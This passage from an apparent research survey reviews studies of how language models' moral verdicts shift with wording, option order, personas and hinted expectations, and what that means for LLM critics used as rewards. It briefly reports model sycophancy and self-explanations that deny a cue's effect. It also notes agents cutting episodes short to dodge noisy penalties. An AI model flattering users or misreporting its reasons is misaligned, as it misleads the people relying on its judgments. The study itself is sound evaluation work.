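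The two biases are easy to confuse, because "no" often means doing nothing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tried to measure omission bias independently of framing. In one of their dilemmas, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have him go ahead. In the second, he will do it unless someone stops him, and the question is whether to stop him. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second, so the model can't be choosing by outcome. Lee and colleagues count a double "no" as omission bias, a double "yes" as action bias and one of each as a consistent preference.

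They rewrote 680 ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice as pairs of this kind, of which 657 were usable. A model then answered each pair in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher, and the researchers kept the 218 pairs on which at least one role consistently favoured an outcome that another consistently opposed. On these pairs, the share of double "no" answers was 55% for Gemma-3-12B, 45% for GPT-4o-mini, 11% for Llama-3.1-70B and 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models gave fewer double "no" answers than smaller ones in the same family. The average over eight models was about 30%, compared with about 17% on a random sample of all the usable pairs, so selecting contested dilemmas nearly doubled the rate.

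A model that chose each answer by coin toss would say "no" to both questions in a quarter of pairs and "yes" to both in another quarter. Comparing the two rates therefore helps to distinguish bias from indecision. Gemma-3-12B said "yes" to both in 1% of pairs, so almost all its errors were double "no" answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash said "yes" to both in 23% of pairs, so it leans towards acting.

But "no" means inaction in both of Lee and colleagues' versions, so the rate of double "no" answers can't distinguish a bias toward the word "no" from a bias toward inaction. A third question whose "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would separate the two. Prompts that made the models consider moral principles before answering reduced double "no" answers, although double "yes" answers became more common in some cases.

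### Negated and conditional proposals

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, asked 23 models whether they agreed with proposed decisions in 14 dilemmas. Each dilemma came with four proposals: that the person should do the action, that they should not, that they should pursue the goal even if it requires the action, and that they should not pursue the goal if it requires the action. Agreeing with the first or third, or disagreeing with the second or fourth, counts as endorsing the action. Elkins and Chun sampled each combination of model, dilemma and proposal 30 times and used the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates among the four proposals as the score. A model that endorses the action at rates of 90%, 30%, 80% and 70% scores 0.6.

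The mean score was 0.52, and small open-source models scored 2.2 times as high as commercial ones. Scores also varied by subject within a model. GPT-5.2 scored 0.98 on the financial dilemmas and 0 on the educational ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.00 on the financial dilemmas and 0 on the medical and legal ones. Because the score is a gap between extremes, sampling noise alone can raise it. With 30 samples per proposal, a model that had a 50% chance of endorsing an action under all four proposals would score about 0.19 on average, which is too little to explain a mean of 0.52.

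The larger question is whether the four proposals are equivalent, as Elkins and Chun assume. "She should withdraw her savings" and "she should not withdraw her savings" aren't strict opposites, because someone who thinks the withdrawal is optional can disagree with both. The scoring would record that person as rejecting the action under the first proposal and endorsing it under the second, for a score of 1. Some models had endorsement rates of 80–97% under the negated proposal, which Elkins and Chun connect with earlier evidence that models overlook the word "not". A model that opposed the action and overlooked "not" would disagree with both proposals, but so would a model that considered the action optional. The conditional proposals also state the goal, which is a reason for the action that the plain ones leave out. The audit therefore shows that phrasing changes these models' answers a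 great deal, but not how much of the change is a mistake.

### Separating the stance from the pull of the form

Huang tried to separate the possible sources of the yes–no bias that Cheung and colleagues found. When a prompt says "answer yes or no", "no" is at once the negative verdict, a particular word and the last option listed, and a model might favor it for any of these reasons. Repeating the same prompt can't show which, so Huang varied the three separately, using 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. The revised version of the paper covers 1.35 million calls, at a temperature of 1, to ten models in 23 configurations that differ in how much the model reasons before it answers. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to judge the other two, which are about a vet.

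The basic unit is a pair of questions that differ in one word: "Do you APPROVE" of the action, and "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when asked whether it approves, which means answering "yes". Let p₋ be the probability that it endorses the action when asked whether it opposes it, which means answering "no". Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

where z estimates the stance, from −1 (always against the action) to +1 (always for it), and b is the pull of the form. For a model that treats the two questions as opposites, p₊ equals p₋ and b is 0.

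Suppose p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.4, so the model says "yes" 90% of the time to the first question and 60% of the time to the second. Then z = 0.3, a mild preference for the action, and b = 0.5, a strong tendency to say "yes". Someone who asked only whether the model approves would conclude that it strongly favours the action, while someone who asked only whether it opposes would conclude that it is slightly against it.

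The next step varies the order of the answers. Half of the prompts use "yes or no" and half use "no or yes", and b is calculated separately for each. If b is 0.5 with "yes" first and 0.1 with "no" first, the average, 0.3, is the part due to the word itself, regardless of position. Half the difference, 0.2, is the part due to position. Together they make up the 0.5 measured with the usual order, "yes" first, which Huang calls the apparent bias.

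The remaining 0.3 could still come from the word "yes" or from the affirmative verdict that it expresses. To separate these, Huang replaced the words with letters. The prompt might say to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and other prompts swap the letters' meanings. With two verbs, two assignments of letters and two print orders, there are eight versions of each question. Count every answer that means yes as +1 and every answer that means no as −1. Four averages over the eight versions then measure four different things:

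- The plain average is the pull towards the affirmative verdict, whichever letter stands for it. It equals b.
- The average with the sign reversed for "oppose" questions is the stance, z.
- Reversing the sign wherever "B" means yes gives the pull of the letters.
- Reversing it wherever the letter for yes comes second gives the pull of position.

Because every setting of one factor appears equally often with every setting of the others, the four averages don't contaminate one another.

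### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna

The table gives results for seven configurations from the revised version. In the yes/no columns, a negative number means a bias towards "no" or, for position, towards the option printed last. In the letter columns, a positive verdict number means a bias towards the affirmative answer, and a negative letter number means a bias towards "B".

| Model and reasoning setting | Yes/no: apparent bias | Word | Position | A/B: affirmative verdict | Letter | Position |
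|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5, off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.32 | +0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.32 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
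| Gemini 3 Flash, high | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an apparent bias of −0.91, which is possible only if it answered "no" more than 90% of the time both when asked whether it approves and when asked whether it opposes. Printing "no" first would reduce the bias to −0.48, so position matters, but most of the bias is towards the word itself. When the model answers "A" or "B" instead, the bias towards either verdict almost disappears, which shows that the word is responsible and not the verdict. These figures rest on incomplete data because Sonnet 4.5 often didn't answer in the required format. Only 43% of the planned sets of yes/no answers were complete, and only 46% of the sets of letter answers, which covered 11 dilemmas.

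GPT-5.6 Luna looks almost unbiased on yes/no questions, at −0.08, with a confidence interval that includes zero. With letters, it has the largest pull towards the affirmative verdict of any configuration. The averages imply that Luna answered affirmatively 57% of the time when asked whether it approved of the action and 85% of the time when asked whether it opposed it. Its stance of −0.28 is against the action, but asking only whether it approves would have suggested it was slightly in favour.

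Only reversing the question exposes a model's pull toward "yes", because "yes" then counts against the action instead of for it. Swapping the order of the options leaves the affirmative verdict affirmative, so the pull remains in both orders and in their average. Swapping the letters' meanings doesn't expose it either.

It isn't clear why Luna's yes/no answers show no pull towards the affirmative verdict. If the pulls simply added up, Luna would need an about equally strong pull towards the English word "no" to cancel it. But when Huang used the Chinese words for yes and no as labels and also swapped their meanings, Luna's pull towards the affirmative verdict was +0.36 and the words themselves had almost no pull (+0.02). Perhaps the pull towards the affirmative verdict arises only when the model has to translate its verdict into a label.

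Changing the labels doesn't make a question neutral. Oh and Demberg found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours the word "no" in yes/no questions, but with letter labels it favours "B" instead, by 0.40. The direction of position bias also varies with the model and the labels. People filling in written surveys tend to favour options near the top, while Claude models answering "yes or no" mostly favour the last option. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 favours the first option when the labels are plus and minus signs, and Claude Sonnet 5 has hardly any position bias with yes and no but a substantial one with letters. A correction for position bias therefore has to be based on measurements of the same model with the same labels.

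The polarity of the question decides which way a critic's errors go. A model that says "no" to nearly everything would excuse almost every theft if the template asked whether taking the wallet is wrong, and would penalise almost every action if it asked whether the action is acceptable. Asking both questions recovers the model's stance from many verdicts, but that doesn't show that it also repairs a reward. Huang didn't test questions with "wrong" and "acceptable", so the pull toward one answer may be stronger or weaker with those words.

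### From the first version to the revised one

The first version of Huang's paper, which tested fewer models, found substantial apparent bias only in Claude models. It found almost no pull towards a verdict in any frontier model, and concluded that the bias followed the printed answer and not the judgment. In the revised version, however, seven of the 23 configurations, from GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 5, have a pull of more than 0.2 towards the affirmative verdict when answering with letters. GPT-5.4 mini also has a moderate yes/no bias, so the problem isn't limited to Claude. The revised results still don't suggest that models are disposed to reject things, because where the pull towards a verdict is sizeable, it is towards accepting whatever the question proposes.

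The revision also limits its main finding. Huang reran the experiment on three configurations, using full questions about two complementary actions, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of "approve" and "oppose". Luna's pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from between +0.38 and +0.42 with three different pairs of labels to between +0.07 and +0.13, and none of the three new results was clearly different from zero. A yes/no word bias of −0.29 also appeared where there had been almost none. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias hardly changed, from −0.91 to −0.96, though the share due to position halved. Luna's +0.42 therefore describes its answers to "approve" and "oppose" questions and may not apply to other wordings.

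As with "should" and "should not", answering "no" to both questions can arguably be reasonable, because someone may neither approve of an action nor oppose it, and a yes/no format gives them no other way to say so. Huang acknowledges that forced answers can't fully distinguish neutrality from inconsistency, but offers three reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the results. First, 97.5% of free-text answers committed to a course of action, though this is weak evidence because the prompts included instructions such as "You must decide". Second, and more convincingly, a neutral respondent should also say no to both questions when answering with letters, but Sonnet 4.5's pull towards "no" vanished with letters. Third, Sonnet 4.5 showed a strong pull towards the word "no" while GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning off, showed hardly any, although both were close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas.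 Being undecided therefore doesn't produce the pull by itself.

### Reading the stance without a yes or no

Huang also measured each model's stance in two ways without yes/no answers. The first asks the model to rate how morally acceptable an action is from 0 to 10. The 24 variants of this prompt change the scale to 0–100, reverse its direction, replace "acceptable" with "right" or "should", or ask about the opposite action. The stance θ is the average difference between the ratings of the action and its opposite, after rescaling to 0–1. If a model rates sacrificing one person to save several at 7 out of 10 and refusing to do so at 4, θ is 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3.

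For any one dilemma, θ varied between variants with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, on a scale from −1 to +1. Across dilemmas, θ spanned at least 1.35 points of that scale. Sonnet 4.5 and Luna, which have very different problems with forced answers, had typical standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.15. Most of the remaining variation came from the variants rather than chance, as repeated runs of the same prompt accounted for only 9.8% of it in the median configuration.

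Low variation isn't enough to show that a model has a stance, because a model that rated every action and its opposite at 5 would be perfectly consistent without favoring either. Huang found that the small open-weight model Nemotron-3-Nano came close to this when run without reasoning, rating nearly every dilemma near the middle of the scale. Models with consistent stances can also disagree with one another. On one dilemma about sacrifice, Gemini 3 Flash had a θ of +0.99, while the average for the other frontier models was −0.67. Huang kept the text of the dilemmas fixed, so the steady ratings don't show whether verdicts would hold if the cases were reworded.

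The second method lets the model answer in its own words. Twelve prompts ask what it would do and forbid answering with yes, no or a letter. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then recorded which course of action the model chose, if any, in each of 23,035 answers. When both judges found a choice, they always agreed on what it was. They disagreed only about whether some answers made a choice at all. Huang checked 120 difficult cases by hand without seeing the judges' labels and also disagreed with them only about whether an answer made a choice, matching one judge on that question in 88% of cases and the other in 78%.

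The three methods order the dilemmas similarly. In the median configuration, the free-text choices had a correlation of 0.87 with θ and also with z, the stance from balanced yes/no questions. The methods could still disagree on where approval ends and disapproval begins, which a critic's threshold depends on.

### Which cases the pull affects

Huang combines the ratings and the forced answers in one formula:

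p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The susceptibility m is how far the form of the question shifts the model along its own rating scale, and s sets how sharply its answers change around the midpoint. With m = 0.1 and s = 0.15, an undecided model (θ = 0) endorses the action 66% of the time under one form and 34% under the other, a gap of 32 points. A model with a clear stance (θ = 0.6) does so 99% and 97% of the time. The same shift changes a third of the verdicts on undecided cases and hardly any on clear ones, which fits the evidence from rewording that verdicts close to a tie flip most easily. It also means that a test on easy cases can make a susceptible critic look robust.

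Huang tested the formula on ten new dilemmas with Claude Haiku 4.5, fixing the predictions before decoding any yes/no answers. It predicted an average word pull of −0.44 and a position pull of −0.37, and the results were −0.49 and −0.32. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and for position, assuming the same average as before would have worked better. The average pull can therefore be estimated in advance, but that estimate does not yet show how far off a particular verdict is.

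These effects can also change over time under the same model name. Huang sent matching prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, with its reasoning turned off. One measure of the order effect shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, while a measure of the approve/oppose effect stayed at −0.273. Anthropic says that the weights behind that name are fixed, but that changes in the system that serves the model can cause "minor differences". A developer using a hosted critic would have to measure its biases during training as well as before.

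## How far do personas and hints about the expected answer move verdicts?

A prompt can also push a critic towards a particular answer by hinting at what somebody expects or by introducing a person. In the wallet example, a person can appear in three places. The template may give the critic a persona, such as "You are a retired police officer." It may identify the asker, as in "I took it, and I think that was fine." Or the case may describe the people involved, such as a homeless teenager who takes a banker's wallet.

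A reward designer fully controls the persona, because it is fixed text in the template. The designer also largely controls who seems to be asking, since no user takes part in training. But a sentence that begins with "I", like those in the Jiminy Cricket experiments, makes the agent sound like the person asking. The roles in the case come from the environment, or from the agent if it writes the text and learns to add such cues. For these roles, the designer controls only how a program turns events into sentences.

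### The same cue in both directions

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) ran every case once without a cue and twice with one. The two cues were worded the same except for the option they favoured. With a cue in only one direction, researchers can't tell whether the model followed the cue or would have moved the same way after any extra sentence.

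Their main test is a triage task in which a model chooses which of two groups to save from death, such as three men or five women. The groups have one to ten members each and differ in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality. A second test uses DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday dilemmas such as whether an injured footballer should play in a decisive match. There the cue favours a value, such as courage, without naming an option. The third test, BBQ, measures stereotyping by describing an ambiguous scene with two people and asking, for example, which of them was forgetful. Blandfort and colleagues removed the answer "unknown", so models had to pick someone without evidence. The BBQ answers aren't moral verdicts, so these results belong with the evidence on model judgments in general.

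They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, with and without reasoning, at a temperature of 1. On average, a cue changed how often a model chose an option by 15.0 percentage points on triage, 12.3 on DailyDilemmas and 17.7 on BBQ. When they reran the prompts without a cue, the rates drifted by 1.1, 2.5 and 1.7 points. On DailyDilemmas, cues flipped 14.3% of majority decisions, somewhat more than the 9–12% that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for persuasive sentences in Reddit disputes.

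The table lists the seven cues. A cue backfires when it makes the option it favours less likely. The last two columns give the percentage of statistically significant shifts that were backfires.

| Cue | Average shift on triage (points) | Backfires, triage (%) | Backfires, BBQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three worked examples that favour one group | 21.1 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Role-play: the model is a member of the group | 18.8 | 5.0 | 27.8 |
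| A helpful AI assistant would favour the group | 16.2 | 31.4 | 14.3 |
| The choice would make the user happy | 15.6 | 8.1 | 20.7 |
| The user personally prefers the group | 15.6 | 10.1 | 7.8 |
| People in a survey preferred the group | 10.7 | 30.9 | 1.8 |
| The user heard somewhere that people prefer it | 6.7 | 37.5 | 21.2 |

Individual effects could be far larger than these averages. Without reasoning, DeepSeek picked the older person in 47% of BBQ questions about good behaviour. Adding one sentence about what a helpful assistant would do moved that rate to 2% or 95%, depending on which answer the sentence favoured.

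Most models responded more to the meaning of the cues than to their form. Blandfort and colleagues replaced four of the cues with irrelevant sentences about the same groups, such as a survey finding that one group listens to more jazz. Across three models, the real cues had more than twice the effect of these sentences, except on Llama without reasoning. But even a nonsensical addition to the prompt, a false sum, lowered GPT-5.2's preference for saving poor people by about 11% with reasoning on.

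### Neutral without a cue, uneven with one

Suppose a model saves the young group in exactly half of its choices when the prompt has no cue. A cue for the young raises that to 80%, while the matching cue for the old raises the share of old people saved only to 55%. Blandfort and colleagues measure each push as a change in log-odds, which they call steerability:

s(young) = ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.50/0.50) ≈ 1.39

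s(old) = ln(0.55/0.45) − ln(0.50/0.50) ≈ 0.20

The asymmetry is the difference between the two, about 1.2 in favour of the young. If half the prompts carried one cue and half the other, the model would save the young 62.5% of the time, even though its score is neutral without cues.

A model's score without cues doesn't show how it will react to them. In the triage task, the rich and the poor are each the larger group equally often, so a model that always saves more people scores 50%. This looks neutral, but the model isn't undecided, and a cue has to compete with its rule of saving more people. A cue for the poor may fit another principle the model has learned, such as helping the disadvantaged, while a cue for the rich may fit none.

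Blandfort and colleagues found a significant asymmetry in 44.4% of the apparently neutral conditions on triage and 39.3% on BBQ, or 43.0% and 28.6% after correcting for the number of tests. The triage figure is much better supported because it rests on 135 conditions, compared with only 28 for BBQ. Those 28 probably come from four combinations of model and question set, since seven cues share each baseline. On DailyDilemmas the rate was 8.8%, perhaps because the cues named values that the options don't mention.

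When choosing whom to save, Grok without reasoning picked men and women about equally often. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it save the women in 99% of cases. In a small pilot, GPT-5.2 had to decide which queue of casualties to treat first, one arriving by private ambulance from a wealthy area or one arriving on foot from a bus station. Without a cue, it chose those on foot 47% of the time. It chose those on foot 81% of the time after a note that the chief of emergency medicine preferred them, and 88% of the time after a note that the chief preferred the ambulance patients.

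Uneven responses to cues can also be welcome. On BBQ questions about bad traits, models picked the poorer person 68% of the time without cues. Cues towards the richer person lowered this to 49%, while cues towards the poorer person raised it only to 71%, so the models were easier to push away from the stereotype than further into it. The size of a model's initial bias explained only about 16% of the variation in how unevenly it responded, so a critic's bias without cues gives little indication of how it will respond to them.

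### Cues that backfire

Of the significant shifts, 17.7% on triage and 10.5% on BBQ went against the cue, compared with 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. Most of the variation was between models. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 moved against the cue in about three quarters of its significant shifts on triage and BBQ, while DeepSeek did so in 3% or fewer. The kind of cue also mattered, but no kind backfired reliably on both tests. Surveys backfired often on triage and almost never on BBQ, while role-play backfired often on BBQ and almost never on triage.

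On triage, pushing a model away from an option it already preferred backfired about twice as often (26.1%) as pushing it further towards that option (13.1%). A designer who adds a sentence to counter a critic's bias may therefore make the bias worse.

Blandfort and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning to see why cues backfired. On triage, the models often treated the cue as an invitation to discriminate and overcorrected, for example by saving nine Nigerians rather than ten Americans. The BBQ results gave little support for this explanation. In an analysis limited to DeepSeek with reasoning, only about 5% of BBQ backfires involved explicit resistance or talk of discrimination.

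A user's stated preference can backfire, pushing verdicts the opposite way, even when it is reworded. Without a cue, GPT-5.2 saved the young in 57% of choices. When the user expressed a preference for the old, the rate rose to 63–78% across the original sentence and ten variants, including versions with typos, capital letters and synonyms. Averaging over such variants would estimate the backfire more precisely but would not remove it.

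### What reasoning changed

Reasoning weakened some cues and strengthened others. On triage, it cut the effect of role-play, the user's preference and appeals to the user's happiness by 65% on average. On BBQ, those effects fell by 5% to 26%. But the effect of the worked examples rose by 223% on triage and 251% on BBQ. Backfires on triage fell from 24% of significant shifts to 9% in the models with a reasoning switch.

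The models' written reasoning suggests why. They tended to dismiss a user's wish as irrelevant to the decision, but they took examples as evidence of a hidden rule. After examples that favoured right-handed people, Grok identified the pattern and then looked for a reason why right-handedness might be worth more. A critic's template may include sample verdicts to show the answer format, and if these all happen to condemn theft and excuse lying, a reasoning critic may take that as the rule. On DailyDilemmas, though, worked examples moved verdicts less than on triage, and reasoning didn't clearly reduce the effect of cues overall. Blandfort and colleagues also used only low reasoning effort.

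### Models' accounts of their own choices

After GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, both without reasoning, had made a choice, Blandfort and colleagues asked them whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had worked. A judge model sorted the answers. In conditions where a cue had significantly backfired, 78% of the answers identified the cue correctly but denied that it had affected the choice. Almost none missed the cue.

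That figure mostly describes GPT-5.2, which supplied 5,100 of the 5,200 answers. DeepSeek supplied the other 100 and admitted an effect in 92 of them. The denials may also be true. If a cue raises the share of choices for the young from 57% to 70% and never pushes a choice the other way, it changes 13 answers in 100, and a denial would be true for the other 87. Blandfort and colleagues can show that the cue moved the overall rate, but not which answers it changed. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked the group of three over the group of two because that saved more people, which may well have been the reason. A developer can't rely on such explanations to find out whether a critic is susceptible to cues, and has to run the paired prompts.

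### A persona given to the critic

Developers often give a critic a persona without meaning to test its effect. For instance, Wang's template for rating broken vases cast GPT-3.5 as a morally aware person. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) measured the effect with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard instrument in moral psychology. Its 30 questions cover harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each asks either how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, such as whether somebody suffered, or how strongly one agrees with a moral statement. The answers, on a scale from 0 to 5, are ratings of principles rather than verdicts on particular actions.

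Fifteen models answered every question ten times in the role of each of 100 personas, at a temperature of 0.1. Costa and colleagues then computed two quantities. Robustness concerns variation within a persona. It is

R = 1/σ̄

where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the ten repeated ratings, averaged over all personas and questions. Susceptibility, S, concerns variation across personas. For each question, they take the average rating under each persona, compute the standard deviation of those averages, and then average the result over the 30 questions.

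Suppose a model answers one question under two personas. As a priest, it rates the question 4 nine times and 5 once, for an average of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 0.32. As a stockbroker, it answers 2 every time, for a standard deviation of 0. Then σ̄ is 0.16, R is 6.3 and S is 1.05. The model's answers hardly vary within a persona but depend heavily on which persona it has.

Model family explained 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness. The two Claude models scored 92 and 108, the Gemini and GPT models between 10 and 28, and the DeepSeek, Grok and Llama models between 3 and 5. Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Family explained 54% of that variation, but with 15 models in six families, chance alone could produce a figure that high (p = 0.14).

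Costa and colleagues conclude that post-training, in which developers tune a model's behaviour, determines robustness, while pre-training on large amounts of text determines susceptibility. This is a reasonable guess, but they compared finished models, not the same model at different stages of training.

Robustness is essentially the inverse of the variation between reruns, so a critic can score well on it and still depend heavily on its persona. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the variation across personas was about 80 times the variation between reruns, compared with just over twice for DeepSeek V3. Averaged over models, the authority score was 2.55 without a persona, 4.58 with one of the more extreme personas and 1.64 with another.

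Personas also affect judgments of particular cases. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o judged everyday dilemmas under personas that varied along six dimensions, including age and politics. It tended to blame the narrator more when given a 60-year-old persona. But its average score leaned towards blame with every persona and with none, so the persona changed how much the model blamed the narrator more than whether it did.

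### The person asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. In *SWAY* (2026), six models answered questions with nudges towards and away from a view. On Reddit moral disputes, every model agreed more with a view when nudged towards it. The average sycophancy score, where 0 means no effect, was 0.13 for Claude Sonnet and 0.52 for Mistral. Mistral's score was 1.35 when judging which of two long answers was better. If this holds more widely, hints about the expected answer may bias models more when they compare answers than when they give moral verdicts.

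In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models' replies to users were more agreeable or more non-committal than the same models' independent evaluations of the posts. A critic's task is closer to the independent evaluation, so a critic is probably less sycophantic than measurements from ordinary chat suggest, unless the template makes the agent look like a user who wants approval.

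A model that agrees with whoever asks can also give contradictory verdicts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests this on 1,591 pairs of posts by counting how often a model tells both parties to the same dispute that they are not at fault. Such a model would excuse both a person who took a wallet and the owner who shouted at them, if each told their own side.

### People and feelings in the case

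Some details of a case may properly change a verdict. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied three such details that are known to change human judgment. They started with ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, in which one action breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". GPT-4o rewrote the cases to spell out the benefit of breaking the rule, to describe the victims' suffering vividly, or to replace strangers with family members. The collection has 302 original dilemmas, but not every one allowed all three changes.

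Sauter and Schirmer ran 22 models on each version 60 times, using three forms of question and both orders of the options to largely average out the effect of how the question was asked. Most models became 5 to 15 points more likely to break the rule. Spelling out the benefit had the largest average effect, followed by suffering and then family ties. Models that followed the rules more strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as lenient ones. This is compatible with the evidence that verdicts close to a tie flip most easily, because that evidence compares individual cases rather than whole models.

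People shifted in the same direction, but for different reasons. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, family ties raised the rate of choosing the rule-breaking action by 12.2 points, suffering by 10.5 and an explicit benefit by 8.3. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't reliably shift on the same cases as people. So a developer who checks a critic against human verdicts on plain cases can't assume it will respond to a victim's suffering as people would.

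All of these changes favoured breaking the rule. Because the design had no matching changes that favoured keeping it and no irrelevant changes for comparison, some of the shift could be a reaction to added text in general. Emotion, at least, can shift verdicts in either direction. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), compassion made models rate actions as more acceptable, while anger and disgust had the opposite effect.

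A designer could try to keep such details out of what the critic reads, but that would also remove facts that ought to count. Sauter and Schirmer instead estimated how Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations differ between a plain case and its altered version, then subtracted that difference while the model answered. This could cancel or reverse the shift in verdicts, but it lowered scores on tests of general ability by one to three points. It also suppresses the response to suffering or family ties in every case, including those where a good judge would take them into account.

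## How much noise does the instability add to a reward?

Rewording, option order, personas and hints all change a critic's verdicts, but some of these changes affect a learning agent more than others. Splitting a score into parts helps show which ones.

### What a single score contains

Let the critic return 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "acceptable". Its score for action a under prompt template t is then

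s = v(a) + c(a) + b(t) + u(a, t) + ε

The true value v(a) is the score the designer would want for action a. The shared error c(a) is the critic's error on that action that stays the same under every template. The template's leniency b(t) shifts the scores of all actions by the same amount, and u(a, t) is the error specific to that action and template. The sampling noise ε is the only part that changes when the same prompt runs again.

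Suppose keeping the wallet is wrong, so v = 1. Averaged over all sensible templates, the critic outputs "wrong" 85% of the time, so c = −0.15. The designer's template makes all verdicts slightly more lenient (b = −0.05), and its phrase "keep the wallet" sounds more innocent than "pocket the wallet" (u = −0.10). With this template, the critic therefore outputs "wrong" on 70% of calls. Each call returns 1 or 0, so ε is +0.3 or −0.7.

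If an agent takes the wallet 100 times and receives 100 verdicts, the sampling noise in their average has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 0.05. After 10,000 verdicts it is 0.005. The average verdict approaches 0.70 because c, b and u are the same on every call, so only the sampling noise averages out in a run that keeps one template. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, also describe repeated scoring by model judges as averaging over per-call noise.

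Two common shortcuts, storing a single verdict per case (as An and Du did) and setting the temperature to zero, turn sampling noise into bias. At temperature zero, the 70% becomes 100% and the wallet case receives the full penalty. If the template had lowered the rate to 45%, temperature zero would have removed the penalty, whereas a critic that samples its answers would still have applied almost half of it on average.

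*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) splits the score differently, for any judge that must weigh several people's interests. It separates errors in estimating how much each person benefits, drift in the weight the judge gives each person, and leftover noise. Many moral cases require this kind of weighing. A critic could correctly estimate what the finder gains and the owner loses, and still reverse its verdict because the weight it gives each of them changed.

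### Leniency in groups and in long episodes

A template's leniency often has no effect on training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, write the expected reward of an answer as

E[reward] = ρ + J × r*

where r* is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and ρ is the rate at which the critic accepts bad answers. J is Youden's index, one minus the rates of the two kinds of error. It is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for a useless one. The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is good.

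GRPO compares several answers to one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which removes ρ. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and half the group is good. The average reward is 0.6, so good answers score 0.3 above it on average and bad ones 0.3 below. A more lenient template that accepts 95% and 35% raises the average to 0.65 but leaves these differences unchanged. But if the critic already accepts nearly every good answer, a more lenient template will mostly accept more bad ones, which lowers J.

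In the simulated town, by contrast, the critic judges every step the agent takes. Suppose it labels 5% of harmless steps "wrong". With the norm weight λ at 2, these errors reduce the reward by an average of 0.1 per step, which adds up to 2 over a walk of 20 steps and 10 over a walk of 100. If exploring earns less than 0.1 per step, the agent does best to end the episode as soon as it can, even though it has done nothing wrong. A bonus for every "acceptable" verdict has the opposite problem, since it rewards the agent for prolonging the episode.

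When all episodes have the same length, the expected penalty from false alarms is the same for each and cancels when episodes within a group are compared. When lengths differ, it doesn't cancel, because longer episodes collect more false alarms on average. Dividing the penalty by the number of steps would fix that, but a theft in a 100-step episode would then be penalized a fifth as much as one in a 20-step episode. Subtracting the critic's false-alarm rate from every verdict avoids both problems, provided somebody has measured the rate.

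### How errors shrink the penalty

Assume that the critic errs on a share e of its verdicts, equally often in both directions. An agent that takes the wallet then pays λ with probability 1 − e, for an average penalty of λ(1 − e). If it leaves the wallet, the critic still says "wrong" with probability e, for an average penalty of λe. The agent's choice depends on the difference,

λ(1 − e) − λe = λ(1 − 2e) = λJ

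so with equal error rates J = 1 − 2e, and the agent leaves the wallet only if λJ exceeds what it gains by taking it. The table assumes a gain of 1.

| Error rate e | J | Effective penalty at λ = 2 | λ at which taking and leaving pay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.8 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.4 | 5.00 |

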